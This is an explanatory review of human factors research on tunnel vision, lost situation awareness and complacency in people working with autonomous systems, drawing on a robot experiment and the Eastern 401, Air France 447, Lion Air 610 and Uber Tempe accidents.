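# Tunnel vision, lost situation awareness and complacency when people work with autonomous systems

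## The three failures and the claim that joins them

People now share a lot of work with machines that make some decisions without them, such as aircraft autopilots, cars that steer themselves, military drones and software agents. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment, describe three ways people fail when working with these machines. People fix on one thing and miss the rest, lose track of what is happening, or stop checking the machine. A common explanation is that all three failures come from the frustration of working with a machine whose actions people can't make sense of.

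*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which French defence staff sat in a closed room and steered a ground robot by joystick, seeing the terrain only through the robot's camera. They had to bring the camera within a metre and a half of a target and read the short message on each side. When one operator was nearly there, the robot turned and headed for its base. The operator pulled it back, but it left again when the operator released the joystick. Meanwhile, on the same screen, the battery icon had turned orange, the guidance mode had flashed and changed, and the mission display read "Back to Base". The operator noticed none of this. Nine of the thirteen operators kept trying to steer the robot back to the target.

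The operator shows tunnel vision by watching the camera picture while the warnings are somewhere else. The operator has also lost track of events and could not say why the robot is leaving. Complacency is harder to see, because an operator struggling with a robot does not seem to trust it too much, although this one has also failed to check its battery.

### Teams and tools

In a human-autonomy team, one or more people work on a shared task with one or more machines that choose some of their own actions, and the people and machines depend on each other. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish this from using an automatic tool by comparing an autopilot with a drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, and can easily verify that it is doing its fixed job. To work with the drone,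 the pilot has to give up control and believe that it will help when needed.

Lyons and colleagues require five things of such a team. The machine must be able and authorized to act by itself, it must communicate, and its communication must let the person understand what it is about to do. The person and machine must share a working understanding of the task and of each other's strengths, and each must need the other to get the job done. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, adds that the machine should have its own role on the team.

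The border between tool and teammate is less clear than these lists suggest. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, says that automation carries out predetermined functions while autonomy selects among courses of action under uncertainty. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, call a cruise missile automatic because people made all its choices before launch. By that test the robot in the scene is automatic too, since its designers decided in advance that a low battery would send it home. To the operator, however, its return looked like a decision, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on the observer, since machines are algorithms either way. Some researchers reject the word "teammate". *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an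 AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports the objection that such language can hide the human labour behind an AI system or credit a machine with work that people did.

Research on automation goes back decades, while research on teams of people and autonomous systems is newer and more limited. A finding about pilots and autopilots may well hold for a person working with a machine that chooses more freely, but researchers still have to show that it does.

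### Tunnel vision and perseveration

Attentional tunnelling, or tunnel vision, means keeping attention on one display, task or explanation for so long that other important information is missed. Looking at one display for a long time is not tunnelling by itself, because some tasks require it. Anyone reading a sign through a robot's camera has to look at the camera picture, and even the four operators who noticed the low battery looked at it about four fifths of the time.

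Perseveration is carrying on with a goal or action after the situation has made it pointless or dangerous. Dehais and colleagues borrow the idea from neuropsychology, where one form is called "stuck-in-set" because the person keeps applying a way of seeing the situation that no longer fits it. Perseveration shows in what a person keeps doing, whereas tunnelling is about where attention goes, which an eye tracker can detect. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A pilot may press on towards a closed runway after reading every instrument, and a controller may stare at one screen without doing anything wrong until an alarm sounds on another.

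Two further terms describe what triggered the operator's reaction. An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. An authority conflict occurs when a person and a machine pursue incompatible goals and each can override the other. Tessier and Dehais analyse such conflicts by asking who can take control of a given resource from whom. If both sides can retake it at any time, control may pass back and forth indefinitely, which is roughly what happened with the joystick.

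Surprise can occur without conflict. An autopilot that quietly changes mode surprises the crew when they find out, even though there was no struggle over the controls. When an experiment stages both surprise and conflict, it is hard to tell which one caused the harm.

### Losing situation awareness

Situation awareness is the standard term for keeping track of a situation. Most researchers use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out in three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things around you that matter, Level 2 is understanding what they mean, and Level 3 is predicting what they will do next.

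The operator of the robot failed at level 1 by not seeing the orange icon. Someone who saw it but did not connect it with the robot's departure would have failed at level 2. Someone who made the connection but did not foresee that the robot would leave again when the joystick was released, or run out of power in the field if it stayed, would have failed at level 3. A failure at a lower level usually impairs the levels above it, so when people in an experiment are poor at forecasting what a machine will do next, the failure may have begun at any of the three levels.

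People working with an autonomous partner also have to keep track of its mode, its limits and what it is about to do. The National Academies point out that it is no use for one team member to have information if the member who needs it does not. In the scene, the robot's own systems had registered the low battery, but the information had not reached the team member who needed it. The same report cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance, though the count alone doesn't show how many other studies looked for the link and didn't find it.

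People can lose situation awareness without being surprised. Someone who has watched a machine do a task for a long time may be slow or unable to take over, which researchers call being out of the loop. *Human control of AI systems* describes such an operator as having little or no situation awareness, and as slow to identify a problem or incapable of responding to it. That description doesn't require the machine to have behaved strangely beforehand or the operator to have been annoyed.

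### Complacency and automation bias

In this field, complacency refers to how people check a system, not to smugness as in ordinary speech. The usual definition comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It applies when a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performance visibly suffers as a result.

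Each feature rules out some cases. A person with no duty to watch the machine cannot be complacent about it. An operator who hardly ever looks is not strictly complacent either if the machine happens to run without a fault, because nothing has gone wrong. The standard is difficult to set, because a machine that almost never fails needs checking less often than one that fails every hour. A study that describes people as complacent without working out how often they should have looked has left out this step.

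Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on people who run ships from shore, uses the customary names for these errors, commission for the first and omission for the second. Complacency is a failure to check carefully enough, whereas automation bias is an error in the decision itself. Suppose a hospital program recommends the wrong dose. A doctor who reads the patient's chart, sees that the dose looks high and prescribes it anyway because the program recommended it shows automation bias but not complacency. A doctor who prescribes it without opening the chart shows both. Parasuraman and Manzey thought the two overlap for this reason, with attention at the root of both.

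Not everyone uses the words this way. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people directing a robot at a distance, measured "complacency" by asking how comfortable and easy the teamwork felt. Participants scored higher with a robot that could plan, but the score measures satisfaction, not how often they checked the robot. There is also a dispute over whether "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are scientific terms or only labels that people attach after something has gone wrong.

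### Frustration and its stand-ins

Frustration is the unpleasant, aroused state of being blocked from a goal. The blocked goal distinguishes it from stress, surprise and workload. Stress is a broader reaction to demand or threat, and a person can be under great stress while everything goes to plan. Surprise is the response to something unexpected, which may be welcome. Workload is how much a task requires of a person, and heavy work can be absorbing and even pleasant. All of these may occur together when a machine goes wrong, so researchers can easily measure one and write about another.

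The robot experiment shows the difficulty. Dehais and colleagues define a conflict as being unable to reach a goal that matters, which is very likely to frustrate people. They recorded heart rate, which they interpreted as a sign of stress and mental effort, and participants reported feeling surprised. The researchers did not measure frustration. The operators who kept grabbing the joystick were probably frustrated, but the data don't show how frustrated they were, or whether the most frustrated operators were the ones who missed the warnings.

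NASA's Task Load Index, the best-known workload questionnaire, counts frustration as one of six components of workload, and its frustration question asks about irritation and stress together. A study that reports only the total score therefore mixes frustration with mental demand, effort and time pressure. Reviews often mention frustration without defining it. For example, *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) says AI outputs that fail to meet a team's goals can lead to frustration.

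### The claim as a chain

The claim is that when a machine does something its operator cannot explain, the operator becomes frustrated. The frustration then narrows the operator's attention, makes them lose track of the situation, and leads them to stop checking the machine. Frustration could cause any one of these effects without causing the others.

The start of the claim is ambiguous, because "unexplained" can mean that the machine gave no reason or that the person did not take in the reason it gave. The robot's behaviour was unexplained in the second sense, since three changes on the screen signalled the low battery and the operators had practised for that event. A better explanation from the robot might not have helped, because the operators did not look at the one they had.

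In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants who saw unexpected behaviour that was not a failure wanted to know the reason for it and to understand how the robot perceived its environment. This is good evidence that unexplained actions make people curious, but not that they make people frustrated. Curiosity may turn into frustration when no answer comes, particularly if the action also blocks something the person is trying to do, but people can also want an explanation while staying calm.

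The closest published match to the whole chain is a diagram by Tessier and Dehais, who call it a vicious circle. An unexpected change of plan produces an authority conflict, which takes up most of the operator's mental capacity and makes their attention tunnel. The operator then misses alarms and other critical information and becomes less aware of the situation, so the machine's next action is even more unexpected. The circle includes neither frustration nor complacency. Tessier and Dehais do say that conflicts cause "cognitive and emotional disorders" in pilots, but in their account the conflict itself is enough to produce tunnelling. Frustration could then be a by-product, while the effort of making sense of the conflict causes the harm. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would have to vary frustration while holding the surprise constant, or at least measure frustration and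 check that it predicts who fails.

Of the three failures, complacency fits the claim worst. Tunnelling is too much attention to one thing and complacency is too little attention to the machine, so it is unclear why one emotion should produce both. An operator whom a machine has just thwarted seems likely to watch it more closely or switch it off. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* predicts that frustration will come with less trust and resistance to using the system, which is close to the opposite of complacency. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working with several drones, stress and workload were lower at the two higher levels of autonomy, and signs of complacency appeared at one of these levels. That kind of complacency seems to result from things going smoothly.

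Tunnel vision and complacency are not strict opposites, however, because attention is limited and focusing on one thing leaves less for others. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists complacency about automation, alongside dealing with a fault, among the conditions that create tunnelling. For example, a pilot who trusts the autopilot to hold altitude can become absorbed in a problem with a warning light. The nine operators who fought the robot never glanced at the battery panel while the robot was trying to leave, and an observer counting glances might score them as complacent. But complacent people don't look because they expect all to be well, while people with tunnel vision don't look because they are absorbed in something else. Glance counts alone cannot distinguish the two, so a study also needs to record where the person's attention went and what they believed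 about the machine.

Frustration might still lead to complacency if a person who has tried and failed to make sense of a machine gives up and lets it run. This is plausible, but it is a different process from the narrowing of attention and needs its own evidence. According to the maritime review, complacent operators take in less of the raw information and lose situation awareness as a result, and Tessier and Dehais say tunnelling has the same effect. If they are right, lost awareness may result from the other two failures and not directly from frustration.

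Four kinds of evidence bear on these links. Accident reports document real failures and the harm they caused, but investigators must infer what the operator saw and felt, and they cannot rerun the flight with a clearer autopilot. Theory offers reasons why frustration might or might not narrow attention, and researchers need data to choose between them. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing, such as how much the machine explains, and see whether the failure follows, though usually with few people, short tasks and low stakes. Logs, interviews and surveys from systems in use cover real work over months or years, but generally without a comparison group, which makes it hard to tell whether one thing caused another or they merely happened at the same time.

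## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators use flight recorders, voice recordings and survivors' accounts to reconstruct what the machine did and how people responded. Their reports are a fairly good test of one part of the claim, that the machine's odd behaviour comes before the failure. But in two of the four accidents described here, people had stopped watching while the machine still seemed to be doing its job.

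### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the dark Everglades to work on the problem. The times below come from *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

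At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while trying to put it back. At 23:37:08 the captain sent the third crew member into a bay under the cockpit to look at the nose gear through a sight. At about this time, a light push on the control column released the autopilot's altitude hold. The captain may have leaned on the column while turning to speak. From then on the autopilot held the angle of the nose instead of the altitude, and any further touch on the column could change that angle.

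The aircraft lost 100 feet, and a pilot corrected the drop after about half a minute. At around 23:39:30 one or both pilots began easing back the throttles, probably because the speed had crept up, and the aircraft started to sink. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime warned that it was 250 feet off its altitude. Nobody in the cockpit commented. A minute later a controller whose screen showed 900 feet asked how things were coming along, and the crew asked to turn back. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," and asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The aircraft hit the ground at 23:42:12. Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more later. Investigators found that both bulbs in the nose-wheel light had burned out.

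The crew could have seen the descent on the altimeters and vertical speed indicators, which were working. The change in the autopilot was harder to notice, since the only signs were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from a panel. The airline also didn't allow its pilots to fly in the mode the autopilot had switched to, so they had little experience of how small a push would move the nose.

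The NTSB concluded that nobody noticed the descent because the crew was preoccupied with the light, a problem now called tunnel vision. The first officer's last question shows that the crew had also lost situation awareness. The evidence for complacency is less direct. The investigators wrote that crews in general relied too much on automatic equipment, and noted that good practice requires one pilot to watch the flight at all times, which the captain had not ensured.

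Their analysis does not mention frustration, though the published transcript of the cockpit recording briefly shows some. At 23:38:34 the captain swore at the "twenty-cent piece of light equipment" the crew were fiddling with, and there was laughter. By then they had been working on the light for more than four minutes, and the altitude hold had already disengaged. The captain was irritated with the light fitting. The crew can't have been frustrated by what the autopilot had done, because they hadn't noticed it.

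### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, traces the start of the accident to ice crystals that blocked the probes measuring airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot announced that they had lost the speed readings.

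The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and slowed until it was close to a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating "stall", and the warning sounded for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning had just stopped because the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the readings it depended on. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling up, which silenced it. The recording ends at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228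 people on board died.

The machine's behaviour was only partly unexplained. The BEA found that the crew got no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. Instead, they saw the consequences in a list of messages that kept changing as they read it. They still worked out almost at once, without help, that the speeds were lost, but they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. After that, they couldn't explain the motion of the aircraft, which was following the copilot's own inputs.

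Of the three failures, lost situation awareness has the most support, since neither pilot ever identified the stall. Tunnel vision is a possibility, as the BEA suggests that the second copilot's anxious efforts to get the captain back narrowed his attention enough for him to miss the stall warning. The investigators also considered that the pilots may not have picked out the warning because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. Or the copilot flying may have heard the warning but disbelieved it because he took the shaking and noise as signs of flying too fast. These explanations place the failure at different levels of situation awareness, and the recordings don't show which is right.

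Something like automation bias may have played a part, though nobody accused the crew of complacency. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and then came back showing a nose-up command. The investigators thought the copilot may have followed it without checking it against anything else.

The BEA describes surprise, stress, anxiety and a "general incomprehension", and suggests that the copilot flying was already under strain because the captain had left without responding to his worries about the weather ahead. Of the four accidents, this one comes closest to the sequence in the claim, with an unexpected event followed by strong emotion and a missed warning. But the emotion in the claim is frustration, which the BEA does not mention in its account of the crew's reactions.

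### Lion Air 610

The crew of Lion Air 610 had good reason to be confused, because they were fighting a system they had never heard of. The Los Angeles Times (2019), citing the Indonesian final report, reported that the Boeing 737 Max crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The system, MCAS, was software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a single sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. On this aircraft, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high.

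At lift-off, the same bad reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and the crew also got alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. They asked a controller what altitude the radar showed. MCAS could act only with the wing flaps retracted, so it first pushed the nose down about two minutes into the flight, when the crew retracted them. MCAS stopped when they extended the flaps again, but they had no indication why. A few minutes later they retracted the flaps once more.

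For more than five minutes after that, the MCAS software moved the tail for up to about ten seconds at a time, and the captain moved it back with a thumb switch. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again. This happened more than twenty times. About a minute before the crash, he handed control to the first officer, who used the switch more briefly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

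This was an authority conflict, and the crew could have ended it with two switches that cut off the electric motor moving the tail. According to Code7700, a pilot's commentary on the accident, there is no sign that they tried. They had some evidence of what was happening, because a large wheel beside each pilot's knee turns whenever the tail moves. Boeing relied on crews to treat that movement as a familiar fault and follow a checklist they already knew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the company assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds, and never tested repeated activations of the system in a simulator.

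*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and judged that Boeing set the events in motion. Most of the factors concern design, certification, maintenance and missing information in the manuals. Only the last concerns the crew's performance in flight, specifically their difficulty managing many alerts, repeated activations and radio calls at once. The list does not include tunnel vision or complacency. The crew arguably lacked situation awareness, because they did not understand what was moving the tail, but the manuals had left out that information.

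Perseveration doesn't describe the captain's twenty-odd corrections well, because each one worked and kept the aircraft in the air. His mistake, if he made one, was not looking for a way to stop the machine permanently, and he had seconds between activations to look.

None of the nine factors is an emotion. This captain had more cause for frustration than anyone else in the four accidents, but fear would have been at least as likely, and the findings give no way to distinguish the two.

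The evening before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. A system they didn't know about pushed the nose down, as it did the next day, but they used the cut-off switches and landed safely. The system's unexplained behaviour was therefore not enough on its own to cause the accident. The earlier flight also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could look around while the other two were busy, though one pair of flights can't show whether the extra pilot made the difference.

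### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator's face.

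| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Software switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding the record of her movement at each switch | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software labels her a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
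| 1.2 | Software calculates a collision and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Turns the wheel |

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms might cause violent braking, and they counted on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The software also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road.

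The operator could have seen the pedestrian. Street lights lit the road, and a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could make out a person standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still avoid the collision. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. In the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where the phone was.

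Here the investigators did call the operator's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and they cited laboratory findings that people are worse at catching failures when a system seldom fails. They placed much of the responsibility on Uber. The company's cameras would have shown operators using phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and about five months before the crash Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

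The case fits the usual definition of complacency better than most. The operator had a duty to monitor, the company's rules set a standard, and the failure to meet it had an obvious consequence. It is less certain that trust in the car was the reason. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, which might well produce trust. It might also produce boredom, and a bored person could reach for a phone even while believing the car could well make a mistake.

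There is no sign that the operator was frustrated, or that the car did anything puzzling that might have caused frustration. The only irregular event in the recorded trip came 19 minutes before the crash, when the system signalled that it was disengaging. The operator took the wheel three seconds later, reported the event on a tablet and switched the system back on. The car then drove normally until it was too late to avoid the crash.

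### Eighteen events in which crews lost track of the aircraft

Four accidents chosen because they are famous may not be typical. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which US regulators, airlines and manufacturers study accident data together, examined a larger set of 18 accidents and incidents in which airline crews had lost awareness of the aircraft's attitude or energy. Attitude is the angle at which the aircraft is flying, and energy is roughly its speed and height taken together. Distraction was a factor in all 18. In 17, the crew could see nothing outside that would have shown them which way was up, and in most there was some confusion about what the automation was doing.

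That supports the idea that attention leaves the flight path before crews lose control. But "distraction" covers a crew absorbed in a warning light, a pilot interrupted by a radio call and a copilot trying to make sense of a strange display. Only the last has much to do with unexplained machine behaviour. The attention problems that the industry afterwards asked researchers to study included channelised attention (the pilots' term for tunnel vision), the habit of noticing only what confirms one's first idea, diverted attention, and startle or surprise, but not frustration.

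The figure of 18 out of 18 is also less informative than it looks, because the analysis covered only accidents and has no figure for ordinary flights. If the crew's attention leaves the flight path at some point in nine out of ten ordinary flights, 18 flights picked at random would all contain such a lapse about 15 per cent of the time. Finding it in all 18 accidents would then be weak evidence that such lapses are more common in accidents. If it happens in only half of ordinary flights, the chance would be about one in 260,000, and the evidence would be very strong.

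### What an accident report cannot show

Investigations of single accidents also lack a comparison group, though part of one sometimes turns up by luck. On an earlier lap of the Tempe route, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Nobody was crossing, and if the trip had ended there, no investigator would have looked at the video. The BEA also studied other flights on which airspeed readings had failed. Those crews also tended to treat stall warnings as false, but they did not crash. Ignoring the warning therefore can't be what set the Air France crew apart, and the copilot's climb in the first minute looks more important.

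Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was at the time. The controller who saw 900 feet on the screen for the Eastern flight had reason to doubt the reading, because the equipment could show a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps of the radar and the crew replied calmly when asked how they were doing. The controller also had five other flights to handle.

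The third weakness, that investigators have to infer feelings from behaviour, matters most for the claim about frustration. Even a survivor's account may be unreliable. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. Recorders store control movements, alarms and voices, so they hold little evidence of a feeling unless someone expresses it aloud. A report that doesn't mention frustration is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

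The order of events is clear without knowing what anyone thought or felt, though. The Eastern crew had turned their attention to the light before the autopilot stopped holding altitude, and the Tempe operator was watching a screen while the car drove as expected, so anger at an inexplicable machine didn't start the trouble.

### The dispute over "folk models"

A more basic objection is to the labels themselves. A crew that loses awareness of the aircraft's attitude has almost by definition not been attending to it, so finding distraction in every such event partly reflects how the terms are defined. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a general argument of this kind in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). *Human factors and folk models* (2004), by Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, makes a similar argument with complacency as its main example.

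Dekker and Hollnagel use "folk model" to mean an everyday notion that experts have adopted without breaking it down into measurable parts. For example, a crew is said to have flown into the ground because it lost situation awareness, but the evidence for that loss is that it flew into the ground, so the label only renames the outcome. Dekker and Hollnagel add that such a notion can't be proved wrong, because any accident can be made to fit it, and that people then apply it to situations it was never meant for. They saw "complacency" as an especially bad case because writers tended to define it with equally vague words, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction.

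The NTSB report on the Tempe crash supports criticism of complacency as an explanation for accidents. It quotes a definition of complacency from a NASA document that begins with "self-satisfaction". It then treats the operator's distraction as an effect of complacency, although the distraction is also the main evidence that the operator was complacent.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 with a paper whose title calls situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation "viable, empirically supported" constructs. They mainly argue that researchers can measure these states separately from the outcome. An experimenter can freeze a flight simulator, blank the screens and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are, which gives a score for situation awareness before anything has gone wrong. That score may not match performance. A pilot with a poor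 picture of the situation may still fly safely because the autopilot is working well, and one with an excellent picture may still crash. This mismatch would be impossible if situation awareness were just another name for the outcome. They also argue that the states call for different remedies, since an overloaded pilot needs different help from one who trusts a machine too much.

The reply succeeds for laboratory work, where researchers measured these states. It is weaker for accident reports, because nobody measured the Eastern crew's situation awareness during the flight. It also defends complacency less well than situation awareness, because complacency is not one of the three states it names. The answer to the criticism of complacency came mostly from Parasuraman and Manzey's later definition, which includes a standard for checking the automation.

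Even so, an accident report sometimes contains evidence that doesn't depend on the crash having happened. When the Eastern first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet, he voiced a false belief, which would have been just as false if the aircraft had recovered. The number of glances counted in the Tempe video would be the same if nobody had stepped into the road. Here "lost situation awareness" and "inadequate monitoring" describe things people observed. The operator's state of mind, whether trust, boredom or contentment, is still a guess.

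The same objection applies to frustration. The only evidence that the Lion Air captain was frustrated would be that he kept correcting the aircraft while a machine undid his corrections more than twenty times. A pilot would have to make those corrections to keep the aircraft in the air, whatever he felt.

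## Theories of how confusion and frustration affect attention

Accident recordings contain little about people's feelings, so the idea that frustration narrows attention relies heavily on psychological theory. Several theories could explain why someone struggling with a machine misses a warning. Frustration is central to some of them and absent from others.

### Arousal and the number of cues

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues that a person or animal uses. A cue is any piece of information that guides behaviour, such as a dial or a sound. As emotion rises, people first stop using the cues that matter least to the task. This initially improves performance because they ignore distractions. If emotion keeps rising after that, they begin to miss cues that the task needs, and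 performance falls.

The predicted effect of frustration therefore depends on the task. Reading a sign through a robot's camera relies on one main cue, so a frustrated operator should do it at least as well as a calm one. Reading the sign while watching the battery requires more cues, so the frustrated operator should do worse. If frustrated people got worse at simple tasks too, that would be evidence against Easterbrook's theory.

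Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, connect Easterbrook's theory to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell two shades apart to avoid an electric shock. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the shades were black and white, but learned fastest with a medium shock when they were black and grey. Textbooks later reduced these results to a single curve on which performance rises with arousal and then falls. According to that curve, a very frustrated operator would do badly at any task, but neither the experiment nor Easterbrook's theory supports this.

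Psychologists disagree about which part of an emotion narrows attention. Most readers of Easterbrook think it is arousal, or how worked up the body is. In *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, Sørensen and Barratt (2014) point out that Easterbrook himself wrote of drive, or the motivation to withdraw. They discuss a 2011 experiment by van Steenbergen and colleagues in which pleasant and unpleasant pictures both widened people's pupils, a sign of arousal, but only the unpleasant ones narrowed attention. Sørensen and Barratt reply that their own laboratory raised alertness without emotional pictures, by varying when people expected a display to appear. The more alert participants were better at picking out targets from distractors, though they tended to hold fewer items in visual memory. They conclude that arousal narrows attention by itself and that a threat adds to the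 effect.

This research doesn't fit frustration well, because frustration is unpleasant but not necessarily threatening, and a frustrated person usually wants to reach something, not get away from it. Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues describe a dispute over whether attention narrows according to how pleasant a feeling is or how strongly it makes a person want to approach or avoid something. In a 2008 experiment, pictures of desserts narrowed attention more than pictures of rocks, which the experimenters attributed to people wanting the desserts. If they were right, an operator's attention would narrow just before reading the sign even when everything was going well. Frustration would narrow it further only by making the operator more eager to read the sign.

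Arousal may not always narrow attention. *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link between Arousal and Focus* reports eight studies suggesting that people treat arousal as information, for instance about how urgent something is. An operator with a racing heart might stare at the sign if they think it is urgent to finish, but search the whole screen if they think it is urgent to find out what is wrong.

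The same event could also cause both frustration and narrowed attention. *Myths of trauma memory*, which reviews research on memory under stress, mentions "attention magnets", things that naturally draw the eye and also upset people. A robot driving away from its target could well be one. It would both hold the operator's gaze and annoy them, so a study could find that the most frustrated people had the narrowest attention even though frustration had not caused the narrowing.

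### Goals that are hard to drop

Another theory starts from conflict, which occurs when a person can't reach a goal that matters. Dehais and colleagues list several things that can block such a goal, so a machine's unexplained behavior is only one possible cause of conflict. Displays may contradict each other, the person may misunderstand the system or lack the mental capacity, another agent may interfere, or the weather may worsen. The goal may matter for safety, or because time or money is short.

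In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron use landing a plane to distinguish a conflict from an ordinary mismatch. A pilot who plans to land with the wing flaps at setting 2 but has them at setting 3 can still land, so this is only a mismatch. Not being able to see the runway is a conflict, because the landing depends on seeing it.

A conflict can then start the vicious circle that Tessier and Dehais describe, in which the pilot concentrates on the blocked goal and misses alarms. The circle is hard to escape because the pilot misses the information that would have persuaded them to give up the goal.

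*Momentary lapse of control*, a review of research on perseveration by Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues, suggests that people keep pursuing a goal because interrupting an activity can produce a feeling of loss, which raises arousal and focuses attention on finishing. This is close to frustration, though the person need not be angry or even puzzled. *Why the stability-flexibility-dilemma should be taken into consideration when studying pilots multitasking* offers an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. People need to maintain a goal so that they aren't diverted by every distraction, but this stability also makes it harder to change goals when they should. Well-practised sequences of actions make multitasking easier but behaviour less flexible.

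The theory predicts that people will persist with a blocked goal even when every machine is working normally, and that they will persist more when the goal matters more. The GHOST work supports at least the prediction of persistence. In a preliminary test with ten pilots in a flight simulator, one pilot mistook another point on the map for the refuelling area. He flew there, saw that the fuel level hadn't risen, assumed he had missed the spot and went round again until the tank was empty, although the correct map was on display in the cockpit.

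In the main experiment, in December 2002, fog or bad weather made a landing near Toulouse unsafe, and the right decision was to return to the departure airport. None of the seven pilots who flew without help turned back. Four crashed, and three landed when the runway happened to appear through a gap. The pilots were perseverating even though the aircraft had done nothing unexplained. The researchers did not measure frustration, though one pilot in the preliminary test and another in the main experiment described growing stress. The results are also limited evidence of how hard it is to give up a goal in a real cockpit, because the group was small and a simulator poses no real danger.

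### Attracting attention and releasing it

The psychologist Michael Posner described a shift of attention as a series of operations, in which attention lets go of one object, moves, and then settles on another. People can therefore fail to let go of what they are attending to even when an alarm is loud and clear. *Momentary lapse of control* cites patients with damage near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, who have trouble redirecting attention. Magnetic pulses over the same area can produce similar trouble in healthy volunteers.

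If people have trouble shifting their attention, another alarm will do little, and removing what holds their attention will do more. GHOST was based on this idea. When pilots kept trying to land, an experimenter blanked the instrument they were using to find the airport, showed short messages in its place for a few seconds, and then sent an explanation to the central display. Nine of the twelve pilots who received this help turned back. Two of the others said they had persisted on purpose to see what the simulator would do. The last said he had become obsessed with landing and had not noticed any of the messages. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, also found that this kind of help reduced excessive focus in people operating a ground robot.

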